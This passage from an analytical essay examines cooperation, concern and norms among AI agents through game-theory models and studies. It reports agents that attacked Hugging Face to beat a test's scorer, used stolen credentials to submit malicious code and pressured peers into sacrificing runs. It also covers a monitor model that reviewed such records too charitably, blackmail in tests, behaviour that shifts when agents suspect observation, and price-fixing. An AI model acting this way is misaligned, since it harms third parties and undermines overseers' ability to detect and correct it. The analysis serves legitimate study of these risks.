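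The agents didn't need to attack the company. They had worked out early on how to produce the right flag for any task, but they had read a paper about the test and believed that the scorer would check how they got each flag. They attacked the company to get around that check instead of submitting the flags. According to Wijk and colleagues, OpenAI hadn't switched on any such check, so the agents could have got perfect scores by handing in the flags they already knew how to produce.

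The agents' behavior makes sense if they gave little or no weight to Hugging Face's losses. Even a small chance of learning something useful would then have been enough reason to act, much as Russell's robot presses the button whenever there is any chance that the human will switch it off. The behavior is hard to explain as hostility, because an agent that wanted to hurt the company would have had no reason to spend days on the details of a scoring program.

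The agents understood what they were doing. Their instructions clearly restricted them to the specified flaw, and they recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task and unethical. Dung argued that an agent could correctly judge what is right and still not be moved by it, and these agents came close to that description. At least one, however, refused to join because it considered the activity malicious.

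Greater ability made the attack possible. The agents shared what they found and divided up the work, and Wijk and colleagues think even very long-running agents would probably not have reached the same results alone. But the incident is poor evidence about whether a more intelligent model is more inclined to attack. About 95% of the agents involved were copies of a research model that OpenAI never intended to release and describes as highly persistent, and about 5% were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. We can't say which model was more willing to attack without knowing how many copies of each faced an impossible task. The investigation also did not cover how training had produced the behaviour.

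The evidence about motive comes from what the agents wrote, which was too much for the investigators to read, so they delegated most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved. They say that it made mistakes and may have described the agents too charitably. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, though the investigators say they noted every removal that was important to their conclusions.

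### Agents that gave up their own task

In the same records, some agents did things that a purely self-interested agent would avoid. To learn more about the scorer, the group needed agents to try things that might crash their programs or force them to submit their work early. One agent that coordinated much of the research appointed recruiters, who looked for agents with little time left and persuaded them to volunteer. Several volunteers ended their own runs this way while sending useful information back to the group.

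Some agents needed a lot of persuasion. One had promised to take part, then tried to put it off for two hours. Another agent urged it to keep its word, arguing that it had nothing to lose and that the result would save hundreds of others. It appears to have agreed, though the investigators couldn't confirm that it went ahead. A third agent hesitated because it had a very large budget left, then reasoned: "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational."

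That remark suggests how little concern for others such a sacrifice requires. Many volunteers had already seen the flag and believed that the scorer would fail them for it. Suppose an agent has a probability *q* of passing its own task, and by giving that up it can raise each of *N* other agents' chances by *d*. If it gives each of the others a weight of *w*, it should volunteer when

*q* < *wNd*.

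With 500 other agents and a gain of one percentage point each, *Nd* is 5. An agent that puts its own chance of passing at 2% volunteers if *w* is above 0.004. An agent with a 50% chance volunteers only if *w* is above 0.1, which is close to the weight people typically gave a stranger in the human data described earlier.

The agents didn't always put the group first. One proposed an experiment that would send the others information about the scorer after it had finished, then prepared a more ambitious version for itself. It put the risk to its own task at more than 20%, decided the possible benefit was too small to justify that risk, and removed the experiment minutes before submitting.

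The agents that did volunteer may have done so for reasons other than concern for the others. One researcher told the investigators that OpenAI had trained the agents to collaborate in certain cases, and agents may have treated requests from the group as instructions. In i24NEWS's *AI agents are learning to work together* (2026), Or Rubin, a sociologist at Tel Aviv University, offers three further hypotheses. Training to be agreeable may make models give in to repeated pressure. Models may also imitate the many examples of solidarity and self-sacrifice in human writing. And some developers train groups of agents on a shared reward, so losing one member can benefit the group. The first hypothesis fits the agent that tried to back out particularly well, since it changed its mind only after another agent pressed it.

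### Do models show concern for one another?

*Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo, November 2026) looked for such concern in more controlled settings. It defines *welfare regard* as a disposition to consider how one's actions might benefit or harm others for their own sake, whether or not they are useful to anyone. This is close to what we have called concern. The researchers observed five models in seven settings where models work with, supervise or run experiments on other models.

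The models often behaved as if they had some regard for one another. Claude Opus 4.8 showed the most, followed by Kimi K3, with GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.3 behind them. Opus 4.8 was the most likely of the five to offer support when an agent working under it expressed distress. It was also the most likely to build protections into experiments it designed on other models, such as a way for the model being studied to leave the conversation.

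Opus 4.8 helped more when it had to give up less to do so, as we would expect of an agent with a modest positive *w*. It also showed more regard for larger models and for models that expressed more distress. Both Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro treated models of their own family better than models from other families.

Cassel and colleagues call the regard they measured "apparent" because they can't easily tell why a model acted as it did. A model might add protections to an experiment because it cares about the subject, or because it learned from text in which good experiments include them. It is also uncertain whether AI systems have any welfare to protect, though a disposition to protect it could affect people either way.

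### Does loyalty among agents make outsiders safer?

An agent that makes sacrifices for others is not purely selfish, but it can still help them do harm. The volunteers in the Hugging Face incident were helping a group cheat on a test and break into a company. According to Wijk and colleagues, agents joined the attack partly from a general inclination to help their "peers". If each had cared only about its own score, fewer would have volunteered for experiments that benefited the rest of the group. Cassel and colleagues cite the incident as an example of the danger that misaligned agents will cooperate, though they say it is unclear whether welfare regard was the reason these agents did.

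An agent that cares about some others can do more harm than one that cares about none. Suppose an agent gives one weight to its peers' interests and another to outsiders', and is considering an action that harms itself by 1, benefits its peers by 20 in total and harms outsiders by 100.

| Weight on peers | Weight on outsiders | Value of the action to the agent | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −1 | refuses |
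| 0.1 | 0 | +1 | acts |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | −9 | refuses |

The selfish agent leaves the outsiders alone because helping its peers isn't worth the effort, while the loyal agent harms the outsiders to help its peers. An agent with the same regard for everyone refuses to harm outsiders, far more firmly than the selfish agent does. An agent that puts a weight of 0.1 on its peers needs to put a weight of only a little over 0.01 on outsiders before it refuses too.

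In the vending contest, by contrast, disloyalty helped people outside the agreement. If all three models had kept to it, every customer would have paid at least $2.15. Sol broke it, which hurt its rivals and lowered the price. A count of broken truces therefore measures how a model treats its competitors, and a customer might prefer the model with the higher count.

Loyalty to other models and decency towards outsiders may still go together in some models. Opus 4.8 showed the most regard for other models, and Andon Labs found none of its predecessors' deceptive or power-seeking behaviour in it. But this is one model in two unrelated tests, and it still took part in some price cartels. Neither test included a situation where helping another model meant harming a person, which would separate general concern from loyalty to other models.

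Developers have a practical reason to find out, because they increasingly use models to check other models' work. While studying the attack, Wijk and colleagues noticed that GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent whose records it was reading. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under an innocent description. Sol's summary didn't make clear that this was deceptive. A second copy of Sol, asked to review the incident, replied that the first might have overstated the problem, since the other agents had approved the change. Poor judgement would explain both answers, and the investigators found no sign that either copy was lying, though they weren't confident that they would have noticed a lie.

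## How far do social norms and ethical training restrain capable agents?

The agents that attacked Hugging Face recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their instructions, but most went ahead anyway. The same agents could produce correct flags but did not submit them, because they expected the scorer to check where the flags came from. They were more careful about a rule they expected someone to enforce. Social norms can restrain selfish agents in the same way, while ethical training tries to give an agent its own reasons to behave well.

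### How a norm restrains a selfish agent

In *The Grammar of Society* (2005), the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri defines a social norm as a rule that enough people know and prefer to follow on two conditions: they expect enough others to follow it, and they believe that enough others think they ought to follow it and may punish them if they don't. Most people in a queue would rather be at the front, but they wait because others wait and because pushing in would bring complaints. If everyone else pushed in, many of them would too.

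A self-interested agent cares how others will treat it, but not what they think it ought to do. Suppose two such agents repeatedly play the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, and each round is followed by another with probability *r*. Each agent cooperates until either of them defects, then defects in every later round.

An agent that defects now gets 3 instead of 2, a gain of 1. In every later round it gets 1 instead of 2, a loss of 1. The expected number of later rounds is

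*r* + *r*² + *r*³ + … = *r*/(1 − *r*).

Cooperating is therefore at least as good as defecting when *r*/(1 − *r*) is at least 1, that is, when *r* is at least 1/2.

When *r* is 3/4, the pair plays four rounds on average. The table shows an agent's expected total if it follows the norm and if it defects throughout.

| | Partner follows the norm | Partner always defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent follows the norm | 8 | 3 |
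| Agent always defects | 6 | 4 |

Each agent now does best by doing what its partner does. This fits Bicchieri's description of norms as turning a game in which people are tempted to cheat into one in which they need to coordinate. An agent's choice then depends on what it expects its partner to do. If it thinks its partner will follow the norm with probability *x*, following is worth 3 + 5*x* and defecting 4 + 2*x*, so it follows when *x* is above 1/3.

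Meeting the condition on *r* therefore makes cooperation possible for selfish agents, but not certain. In the game that Proto's students played, the same calculation gives a minimum *r* of only 8%, yet cooperation was generally low when the chance of another round was 50%.

### When the threat loses its force

The calculation assumes that the partner always notices a defection, is likely to meet the agent again and can make it worse off. If defecting gains *g*, the partner notices with probability *q*, and retaliation costs the agent *L* in each later round, a selfish agent cooperates only when

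*q* × *L* × *r*/(1 − *r*) ≥ *g*.

With a gain of 1, the minimum chance of another round is as follows.

| Chance that the partner notices | Loss the partner can impose per round | Minimum chance of another round |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 50% |
| 10% | 1 | 91% |
| 100% | 0.1 | 91% |
| 10% | 0.1 | 99% |
| any | 0 | none is high enough |

An agent lowers *q* when it gets better at hiding what it does, and lowers *L* when it becomes much stronger than its partner. If it doesn't need the partner at all, retaliation is pointless. An agent may also know which round is the last and defect then, as Gemini 3 Pro did. None of these cases involves a change in the agent's motives.

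Greater ability doesn't have to weaken norms, because other agents can use it to detect cheating. If the agents that monitor are as capable as the agents they monitor, the probability of detection, *q*, may even rise. The danger arises when agents are more capable than those monitoring them.

### Who does the punishing?

In the two-player game, an offender who expects forgiveness has less reason to fear retaliation. Defecting against a defector is the selfish thing to do, so the threat looks easy to carry out, but both players would earn more if they went back to cooperating.

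Groups have a harder problem because punishment usually takes a separate effort. Suppose five agents fish in a lake and one takes too much. Any of the other four can stop it by giving up 3 points, and each of the four would then gain 2. Together they would gain 8 points and give up 3, but the one who acts would end up 1 point worse off. Each would prefer someone else to do it, so punishing is itself a social dilemma. The group could punish members who fail to punish, but that also requires someone to make a sacrifice. Reasoning models may be poor enforcers for this reason, and o1 did punish less often than GPT-4o.

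Mild disapproval can help norms spread among agents. Tzeng, Ajmeri and Singh (2024), in *Norm Enforcement with a Soft Touch*, simulated 100 learning agents in a pandemic, with a norm that infected agents should stay out of public places. Healthy agents could force an offender into quarantine, warn it that this might happen, or hint at disapproval by being cold towards it. The agents treated a warning as half as bad as quarantine and a hint as 30% as bad. Societies that used hints as well as quarantine adopted the norm faster, and their members were more satisfied.

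That result depends on generous assumptions. All communication was honest, and agents lost no points for punishing others. They also lost half a point whenever they broke the norm, even if no one reacted. This penalty worked like a small conscience, so the simulation can't show that hints would restrain an agent without one.

### From programmed rules to learned conventions

In the 1990s the computer scientists Yoav Shoham and Moshe Tennenholtz proposed *social laws* for artificial agents. A designer works out in advance which actions to forbid so that agents don't get in one another's way, much as a traffic code lets drivers cross a city without negotiating at every junction. The agents need no motive to obey, because their programs omit the forbidden actions. This works well for robots in a single warehouse, but not for agents that belong to different owners or that can find actions the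 designer didn't think of.

Shoham and Tennenholtz later studied how conventions could arise without a designer when agents favour whatever has earned them the most so far. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, found that language models can also form conventions without a designer. They repeatedly paired up 24 copies of a model at random and had each copy pick a name from a list of ten letters. Both copies gained 100 points if the names matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each copy could see only its own last five encounters and wasn't told that it belonged to a larger group. With three of the four models, the whole population had settled on one name by about the fifteenth round, and groups of 200 also reached agreement.

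The researchers then added agents that always used a different name. These agents could convert everyone else, but the share needed varied widely. In one population of Llama-3-70B, a single agent in 48 (about 2%) was enough. With the older Llama-2-70B, one convention lasted until the new agents made up 67% of the group.

These names are conventions in Bicchieri's sense, like driving on the left. Once others use a name, even a selfish agent gains by using it too, so no one has to resist temptation. The experiment shows that models can form the shared expectations that norms depend on, but it doesn't show that those expectations would stop an agent from taking something it wanted.

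Agents can also learn bad norms from one another. In *Operationalising Rawlsian Ethics for Fairness in Norm-Learning Agents*, Woodgate, Marshall and Ajmeri (2025) warn that agents that copy existing behaviour may learn to exploit whoever is weakest, because what most agents do doesn't show what they ought to do. The Hugging Face agent that pressed another to keep its promise appealed to a respectable norm, but on behalf of a group trying to cheat.

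### The shared fishery

Restraint is much harder when each agent can gain at the others' expense. In *Cooperate or Collapse*, Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) had five copies of a model share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month every agent privately chose how much to catch, then saw what the others had caught and discussed it with them. The remaining fish then doubled, up to the 100-ton limit. If less than 5 tons remained, the fishery collapsed.

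If each agent takes 10 tons a month, the lake refills every time and each agent has caught 120 tons after a year. If they empty it in the first month, each gets only 20. If one agent takes 20 tons while the others take 10, 40 tons are left, which grow to 80. For the lake to refill, the group can then catch only 30 tons the next month instead of 50. If all the agents share that 20-ton cut equally, the overfisher loses 4 of the 10 extra tons it took and ends up 6 tons ahead.

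Piatti and colleagues tested 15 models on the fishery and on two similar problems, involving a pasture and a polluted river. The best, GPT-4o, kept the resource going for the full 12 months in 53.3% of runs. Most of the smaller models used it up in the first month. Models that were better at predicting how much others would take, and how much the lake could then sustain, tended to last longer. Even a selfish agent would want to avoid an early collapse, so the weaker models mainly seem to have failed to foresee it.

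Talking also helped. When the researchers prevented discussion, the four most successful models overused the resource 22% more. Over half of what the agents wrote was negotiation, and only about 1% was excuses or punishment. The agents usually agreed on a limit and relied on one another to keep it.

To test such an agreement, Piatti and colleagues let four GPT-4o agents fish together for three months, then added a fifth that was told to maximise its own profit and ignore the others' welfare. The number of runs that lasted all year fell from 8 of 15 (53.3%) to 5 of 15 (33.3%). In one of the successful runs, the newcomer overfished at first and cut back after the others talked to it. The difference is only three runs, but it is in the direction we would expect if agreements without penalties offer little protection against a selfish member.

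### What if everyone did this?

Piatti and colleagues tested *universalization*, a moral principle they trace to Immanuel Kant, which means asking before you act what would happen if everyone did the same. They added a sentence to each agent's memory saying that if everyone took more than a certain amount, the resource would shrink the next month. Groups lasted four months longer on average.

The sentence also gave the agents the exact sustainable limit, which many of them had been unable to calculate and which would be useful even to a selfish agent. Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues (2025) repeated the fishery experiment in *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"*, with three runs for each set-up. Their results help to distinguish between the two explanations.

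| Model | Months survived, without → with the sentence | Tons caught per agent, without → with |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 1 → 12 | 20 → 120 |
| GPT-3.5 | 1 → 12 | 29 → 89 |
| Llama-2-7B | 1 → 1 | 30 → 20 |
| GPT-4o | 12 → 12 | 71 → 116 |

GPT-4o never overfished in either version. Without the sentence, it took less than it safely could, and adding the sentence raised its catch by 63%. Moral restraint is an unlikely explanation for a larger catch, and knowing the limit is a more plausible one. To find out what the moral question adds, researchers would need to give some agents only the limit and others only the question.

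Curvo and colleagues also tested groups that mixed models. One GPT-4o-mini among four DeepSeek-V3 agents overfished in the first month, then agreed to the others' limit, and the lake lasted all year. With two GPT-4o-minis, it lasted in one run of three. With three, it collapsed in the first month, before the group could discuss anything, so the agents had no chance to learn the norm before the damage was irreversible.

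### Training agents on moral principles

Developers can go further than a reminder and build a principle into an agent's rewards. Woodgate and colleagues used *maximin*, the principle that the worst-off person's position should be made as good as possible. The philosopher John Rawls defended it as a principle of fairness. Four simulated agents tended garden plots with unequal numbers of berries and could eat berries or throw them to one another. An agent earned an extra 0.4 points for an action that improved the worst-off agent's position, and lost 0.4 if it could have done so but didn't.

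Without the principle, eating a berry earned 1 point and throwing one earned 0.5. With it, the researchers lowered the reward for eating to 0.8. Throwing a berry to the worst-off agent then earned 0.9, and eating it instead earned 0.4. The agents learned to throw berries when they were healthy and well supplied and a neighbour was struggling. In the garden scenario, the well-being of the worst-off agent, measured roughly as the days it had left to live, rose from 7.18 to 10.82. The Gini index of inequality in well-being, which is 0 when everyone is equal, fell from 0.20 to 0.10.

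Total well-being also rose under the principle. But the world was tiny, and every agent could see exactly how the others were doing. The bonus was also fixed, so a large enough reward for acting unfairly could outweigh it. If a berry had been worth 2 points, eating it would have earned 1.6 after the penalty, and an agent that looked only at the immediate reward would have let its neighbour starve.

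Language models can receive similar training. In *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) fine-tuned a model on the repeated prisoner's dilemma with rewards based on two moral theories. *Deontological* ethics judges actions by whether they follow a rule, and *utilitarianism* judges them by their consequences for everyone. The training could make a model abandon a selfish strategy it had already learned, and some of what the model learned from the training carried over to other games.

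An agent that maximises the players' joint payoff cooperates even with a partner that always defects, so a selfish partner can exploit it indefinitely. An agent that instead follows a rule against betraying someone who has just cooperated can defend itself, but the rule doesn't cover harms its author didn't mention.

*Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) applies the fishery question more directly. It describes an agent called *homo moralis*, which gives some weight, κ, to the payoff it would get if its partner adopted the same strategy, and the remaining weight to its actual payoff. In a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, if the partner cooperates, cooperating is worth 2 to this agent and defecting is worth 3(1 − κ) + κ, or 3 − 2κ, so it cooperates when κ is above 1/2. The researchers calculated what a moral and a purely selfish agent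 would each choose, then fine-tuned copies of GPT-4o on those choices.

*MoralReason* (2025) objects that Tennant and colleagues tested their model on games too similar to the training game to show that it had learned a general principle. It also points out that both methods train the final choice and ignore the reasoning behind it. A model might have learned only which option to pick in a grid of payoffs. Betley and colleagues' experiment with flawed code shows that narrow training can change a model's behavior far outside the subject of the training, but the effect surprised the researchers, so it is not evidence that developers can direct it.

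### Written constitutions

A company can't write a game for every situation its model will meet, so Anthropic's researchers developed a method that starts from a written list of principles. *Constitutional AI* (2022) describes this method. The model answers a question, criticises its answer using one of the principles and rewrites it. The developers then train the model on the rewritten answers. Next, a model judges which of two answers fits the principles better, and reinforcement learning rewards answers like the preferred one.

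A constitution in plain language can cover far more than a numerical reward, and outsiders can read it and object to it. Affonso suggested that training on a constitution may explain why Claude models cooperate so consistently. But Claude models resorted to blackmail in Anthropic's tests and deceived suppliers in the vending contest. None of these results isolates the constitution's effect, because nobody compared these models with versions that had the same training without it.

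Knowing a principle is also easier than acting on it when that means giving something up. In *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge*, Backmann, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues (2025) placed the prisoner's dilemma and the public goods game in business settings where cooperating was clearly the ethical choice. In one, two companies could respect their users' privacy or violate it to win customers. The researchers gave the models no goal and compared their choices with those they made in neutral versions of the same games.

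| Model | Cooperation in the neutral version | Cooperation in the moral settings |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 32.8% | 76.3% |
| GPT-4o | 20.1% | 68.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 34.0% | 55.8% |
| o3-mini | 20.1% | 46.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.7% | 15.3% |
| Qwen-3-235B | 0.0% | 7.9% |

All nine models in the study cooperated more in the moral settings, but none cooperated every time. In these runs the partner either always cooperated or always defected, so the agent's conduct had no effect on how the partner treated it. The increase is therefore some evidence that moral considerations influence the models independently of retaliation, although the models may not have realised that the partner would never retaliate.

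Cooperating with a partner that always defects is also a demanding test of morality that few people would pass. In some runs, an agent was eliminated if its payoff fell below a threshold. GPT-4o avoided this in every risky round of the neutral version but in only 53.9% of risky rounds in the moral settings. An owner might prefer an agent that stops cooperating with partners that defect.

### Obeying from fear and caring about others

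While someone is watching, a selfish agent that fears punishment and an agent that cares about others may make exactly the same choices. The earlier formula can include both motives. If an agent gives its partner's payoff a weight of *w*, defecting against a cooperative partner is worth 1 − 2*w* to it immediately, and each later round of mutual defection costs it 1 + *w*. When the partner always notices, the agent cooperates if the chance of another round is at least

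(1 − 2*w*)/(2 − *w*).

| Value of *w* | Minimum chance of another round |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0% |
| 0.4 | 12.5% |
| 0.25 | 29% |
| 0 | 50% |
| −0.5 | 80% |
| −1 | none is high enough |

An agent whose concern for its partner (*w*) is above 0.5 cooperates without enforcement, even when it could defect in secret. An agent with less concern may still need the threat of retaliation, but a weaker threat is enough. If the chance of another round is 50%, a selfish agent cooperates only if it is certain to be caught defecting, while an agent with a *w* of 0.4 cooperates even if the chance of being caught is only about one in seven. The threat has no effect on an agent that cares only about its lead over its partner, because retaliation hurts both equally.

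Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive less often when it thought it was being tested, which made it look more like an agent that fears detection. That result has other explanations, but it illustrates a general difficulty with training. Developers can reward only the conduct they observe. If an agent that cares about others and one that only fears detection behave equally well under observation, they earn the same reward, so training cannot directly favour the first. Testers can try to make a model believe that nobody is watching, but a more capable model is harder to fool.

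If an agent values something for its own sake, that value should survive an increase in ability better than fear of punishment does, because an agent usually has reason to protect its final goals, including kind ones. The same stability makes a mistaken value hard to correct, whereas people can change a norm by changing what they praise and punish.

Concern for others also has limits if an agent only weighs it against other goals. An agent with a *w* of 0.1 won't impose a loss of 100 on someone for a gain of 5, but it will for a gain of 20, and a more capable agent may find more opportunities for gains that are large enough. An absolute prohibition applies however large the gain, but it gives a clever agent a reason to look for a harmful act that the wording doesn't cover.

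Unequal power is the hardest case for norms, because a partner that can't retaliate can't deter mistreatment. Some moral principles share this weakness. A *Homo moralis* agent considers what its own payoff would be if others acted as it does. If the others are too weak to take anything from it, it may find that it would lose nothing, and the principle then gives it no reason to hold back unless it also imagines itself in the weaker position. Maximin does better here because it depends on how the worst-off party fares, but it protects only those the designers count. Woodgate's agents, for example, considered only the four gardeners.

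Even if developers learn to instil concern for others reliably, customers may not choose agents that have it. In *Norms for Beneficial A.I.*, Fernandes, Santos and Lopes (2020) simulated a population in which people could delegate decisions to AI systems that understood the payoffs better than they did. Some systems served only their owners, and others aimed at the good of everyone involved. Without regulation, the selfish systems gave their owners the greatest advantage, even though the others would have benefited both their owners and society. The model assumes that people adopt whatever profits them most. Some buyers have other motives, but companies in close competition may have little choice. Fernandes and colleagues also found policies for AI systems that would let adopters gain without making anyone else poorer, but people in the simulation did not adopt them widely unless an outside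 authority required it.

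## What can institutions do when agents' motives cannot be relied on?

An *institution* is a set of rules with some way to enforce them, and it can work without anyone knowing an agent's motives. A tool-hire shop that takes a £100 deposit on a £60 drill doesn't have to judge its customers' honesty, because a thief would lose £40. Similar rules could make cooperation the best choice for a selfish AI agent.

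Tewolde and colleagues compared several such arrangements by having six language models play social dilemmas with one another. The models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one with reasoning and one without. The researchers told every model to maximise its own points.

Two of the four dilemmas were the prisoner's dilemma and the three-player public goods game, with the payoffs given at the start. In the *trust game*, one player decides whether to invest with another, who then decides whether to share the proceeds. Each earns 10 if the first invests and the second shares, but the second can keep everything and earn 20, leaving the first with nothing. A first player who expects this doesn't invest, and both earn 4.

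In the *traveller's dilemma*, two sellers each name a price from $2 to $5. If the prices match, both earn that amount. Otherwise, the cheaper seller earns its own price plus $2, and the other earns the cheaper price minus $2. Asking for $4 against a price of $5 earns $6, which is $1 more than matching it. Each seller gains by undercutting the other until both ask for $2.

With no added rules, the five newer models nearly always defected, whether or not they reasoned first. GPT-4o, the oldest, cooperated about half the time, except in the public goods game, where it kept its points about 80% of the time. The researchers then added one arrangement at a time. In the table, 0% is what the models would earn if all defected, and 100% is what they would earn if all cooperated.

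| Arrangement | How it works | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|---|
| None | Agents play once | 7% |
| Reputation | Partners change each round, but agents see a new partner's record | 23–32% |
| Repetition | The same agents keep playing, with an 80% chance of another round | 59% |
| Mediation | Agents may let a mediator choose for them | 70% |
| Contracts | Agents may sign up to payments that depend on what each does | 80% |

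Tewolde and colleagues prove that selfish agents can sustain full cooperation under any of these arrangements. For arrangements with repeated rounds, this requires a high enough chance of another round. But it is also stable for everyone to defect under each arrangement, so we can't tell from the proof which outcome to expect.

Repetition achieved about 77% of the possible gain in the two-player prisoner's dilemma but only 33% in the three-player public goods game. One likely reason is that a player in a group of three can't withhold its contribution from a cheat without also withholding it from the third player.

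Reputation did worst, partly because the models gave little reward for a good one. They cooperated less with a partner that had cooperated in the previous round than with a partner that had no record. A record can also make an agent that defects to punish a cheat look like a cheat itself. The models' share fell from 32% to 23% when they were also shown the histories of a partner's past partners, although this information should help to tell punishers from cheats.

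### Mediators and contracts

A mediator in these experiments follows a published plan. In the prisoner's dilemma, it could cooperate for both players if both delegate, and defect for a player who delegates alone. If A delegates, B gets 2 points by delegating too and at most 1 by acting for itself. If A doesn't delegate, B loses nothing by delegating, because the mediator will defect on its behalf. Delegating is therefore never worse for B than defecting. GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B still often failed to delegate, and lost points as a result.

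A contract changes the payoffs directly. Suppose both players agree that a player who defects pays 2 to the other. If only A defects, its payoff falls from 3 to 1 and B's rises from 0 to 2. If both defect, the payments cancel out.

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 2, 2 | 2, 1 |
| A defects | 1, 2 | 1, 1 |

A now gets 2 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, whatever B does. The contract applies only if both sign it, but a selfish agent will sign, because without it each can expect 1.

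This contract works even on an agent that dislikes its partner. Once both have signed, A's choice has no effect on B's payoff, so the weight (*w*) A gives to that payoff doesn't affect what A chooses. Hostility matters only when an agent is deciding whether to sign. Signing raises both payoffs from 1 to 2, which is worth 1 + *w* to an agent, so it will sign if its *w* is above −1. An agent that cares only about its lead over its partner has a *w* of −1 and gains nothing by signing.

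The models had to write their own contracts and vote on them. Of the contracts they proposed, 81% in the prisoner's dilemma and 94% in the public goods game made cooperating at least as good as defecting, whatever the others did. In the trust game, which was harder, most models succeeded in only half to two-thirds of cases.

But a binding contract can be unfair, and an agent that bargains badly can lose by being held to what it signs. On the table's scale, Gemini without reasoning averaged 114% under contracts, more than it would have received if every agent had cooperated, while GPT-4o averaged 45%. In the public goods game, Claude averaged 0.85 points, less than the 1 point it would have received if everyone had defected. That figure varied widely between runs, but the researchers describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice" when contracts were available.

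### What happens when users pick the winners

Users may abandon models that earn less. To see how this would affect cooperation, Tewolde and colleagues simulated a population in which each model started with an equal share of the population, then gained or lost share according to its earnings. They couldn't run this simulation for reputation because it doesn't involve fixed match-ups.

| Arrangement | Equal shares | After selection |
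|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 2% |
| Repetition | 59% | 99% |
| Mediation | 70% | 100% |
| Contracts | 80% | 100% |

Without any arrangement, selection removed the agents that cooperated. In a single prisoner's dilemma where half the players cooperate, cooperators average 1 point and defectors 2. GPT-4o was in the cooperators' position, so its share of the population shrank until it had almost disappeared and the others could no longer profit from it. Under the contract above, cooperators earn 2 points and defectors 1, so selection removes the defectors.

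When agents interact repeatedly, the result depends on how common cooperation is at the start. In the earlier example of pairs that play four rounds on average, following the norm of cooperating is advantageous only when more than a third of the population does so. Below that share, competition would eliminate cooperation. The six models evidently cooperated often enough at the start to avoid this.

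The models' explanations of their choices were mostly about maximising their own payoff and how the other players would respond. This supports the idea that rules can produce cooperation without good motives. But the simulation could only change the shares of six existing models. Real competition would also reward developers for building agents that exploit the rules. Tewolde and colleagues leave such agents to future work.

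### Rules for AI agents among people

Governments may find it easier to regulate AI agents than to change how people behave. In *Promoting Cooperation in the Public Goods Game using Artificial Intelligent Agents*, Hintze and Adami (2024) asked whether rules for the agents could lead selfish people to cooperate too. They simulated 1,024 players in a five-player public goods game over 10,000 generations. Each player had some probability of contributing 1 point to a pot, which was multiplied by a factor *r* before all five shared it. Players with higher scores left more copies of themselves in the next generation.

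A player who contributes a point gets *r*/5 of a point back, and so recovers it in full only when *r* is at least 5. Hintze and Adami replaced some of each player's four neighbours with AI agents and tried three rules.

One rule required the agents always to contribute, which made the pots larger but did not make the players more willing to add to them. If *r* is 3, a player who contributes 1 still gets back only 0.6 of it, however many agents contribute.

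Another rule let players set how often the agents around them contributed. The players set the agents to contribute and kept their own points. In this model, the agents' contributions took no points from the players, just as a driver would lose nothing by programming other people's cars to give way at every junction.

Only copying worked. If the player contributed, so did the agents, and if the player didn't, neither did they. When agents make up a share ρ of the four neighbours, a player's decision to contribute brings in 1 + 4ρ points on average, including the player's own. Contributing therefore pays when

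*r* ≥ 5/(1 + 4ρ).

| Agents among the four neighbours | Smallest *r* at which contributing pays |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5 |
| 1 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 1.67 |
| 3 | 1.25 |
| 4 | 1 |

The simulations matched this formula. But in each game, all the agents copied the one player whose score counted. If each agent in a real group of three people and two agents copied one of the people at random, each person would have two-thirds of an agent copying them on average, and *r* would have to reach 3 instead of 1.67. The model also assumes that agents see what people do and copy it without error.

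A headline on the university's announcement, *Can AI make society less selfish?* (Kish, 2026), credits the agents with overriding "natural human greed", but no people took part in the simulation. Each simulated player is a single number, its probability of contributing. *Collective cooperative intelligence* observes that much theory about cooperation similarly leaves out the complexity of individuals, largely to keep the problem manageable.

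*Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* reports an experiment in which real participants cooperated more when they delegated their decisions to an agent. The effect was weaker in groups that mixed people and agents. This result is consistent with the simulated players' selfishness, because the participants' agents played on their behalf, while the losses caused by the simulated players' agents fell on someone else. Together, the two results suggest that whoever controls an agent should also bear the losses it causes.

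### Obeying the law by design

*Law-Following AI* (2025), by Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues, argues that developers should design agents to refuse illegal actions even when their owners order them, at least in high-stakes settings such as government. A corrupt official today needs human subordinates, who may refuse or later testify. An agent that did whatever its owner wanted would remove that obstacle. O'Keefe and colleagues also propose that the law place duties directly on AI agents. They think language models now read well enough to apply ordinary legal texts without programmers translating each law into code.

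Laws contain exceptions that simple prohibitions lack. *Ten Principles of AI Agent Economics* (Yang and Zhai, 2025) points out that the science-fiction rule "a robot may not injure a human being" would prevent a police robot from stopping a dangerous attacker. An agent that followed criminal law could take account of self-defence. But it would also have to deal with vague laws and with laws that conflict between countries.

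Unlike a contract, this proposal still depends on what the agent learns in training. Claude Opus 5 proposed price-fixing again in the vending contest despite knowing it might be illegal. Testing agents before governments are allowed to use them would help, but a capable agent may behave differently once it knows the test is over.

### Who pays when an agent does harm?

Fining an agent has little effect if it owns nothing. Yang and Zhai expect most agents to act for people or organisations, and argue that whoever gives an agent authority to decide accepts responsibility for the results. For example, someone who leaves all the driving to an AI accepts the consequences of its mistakes.

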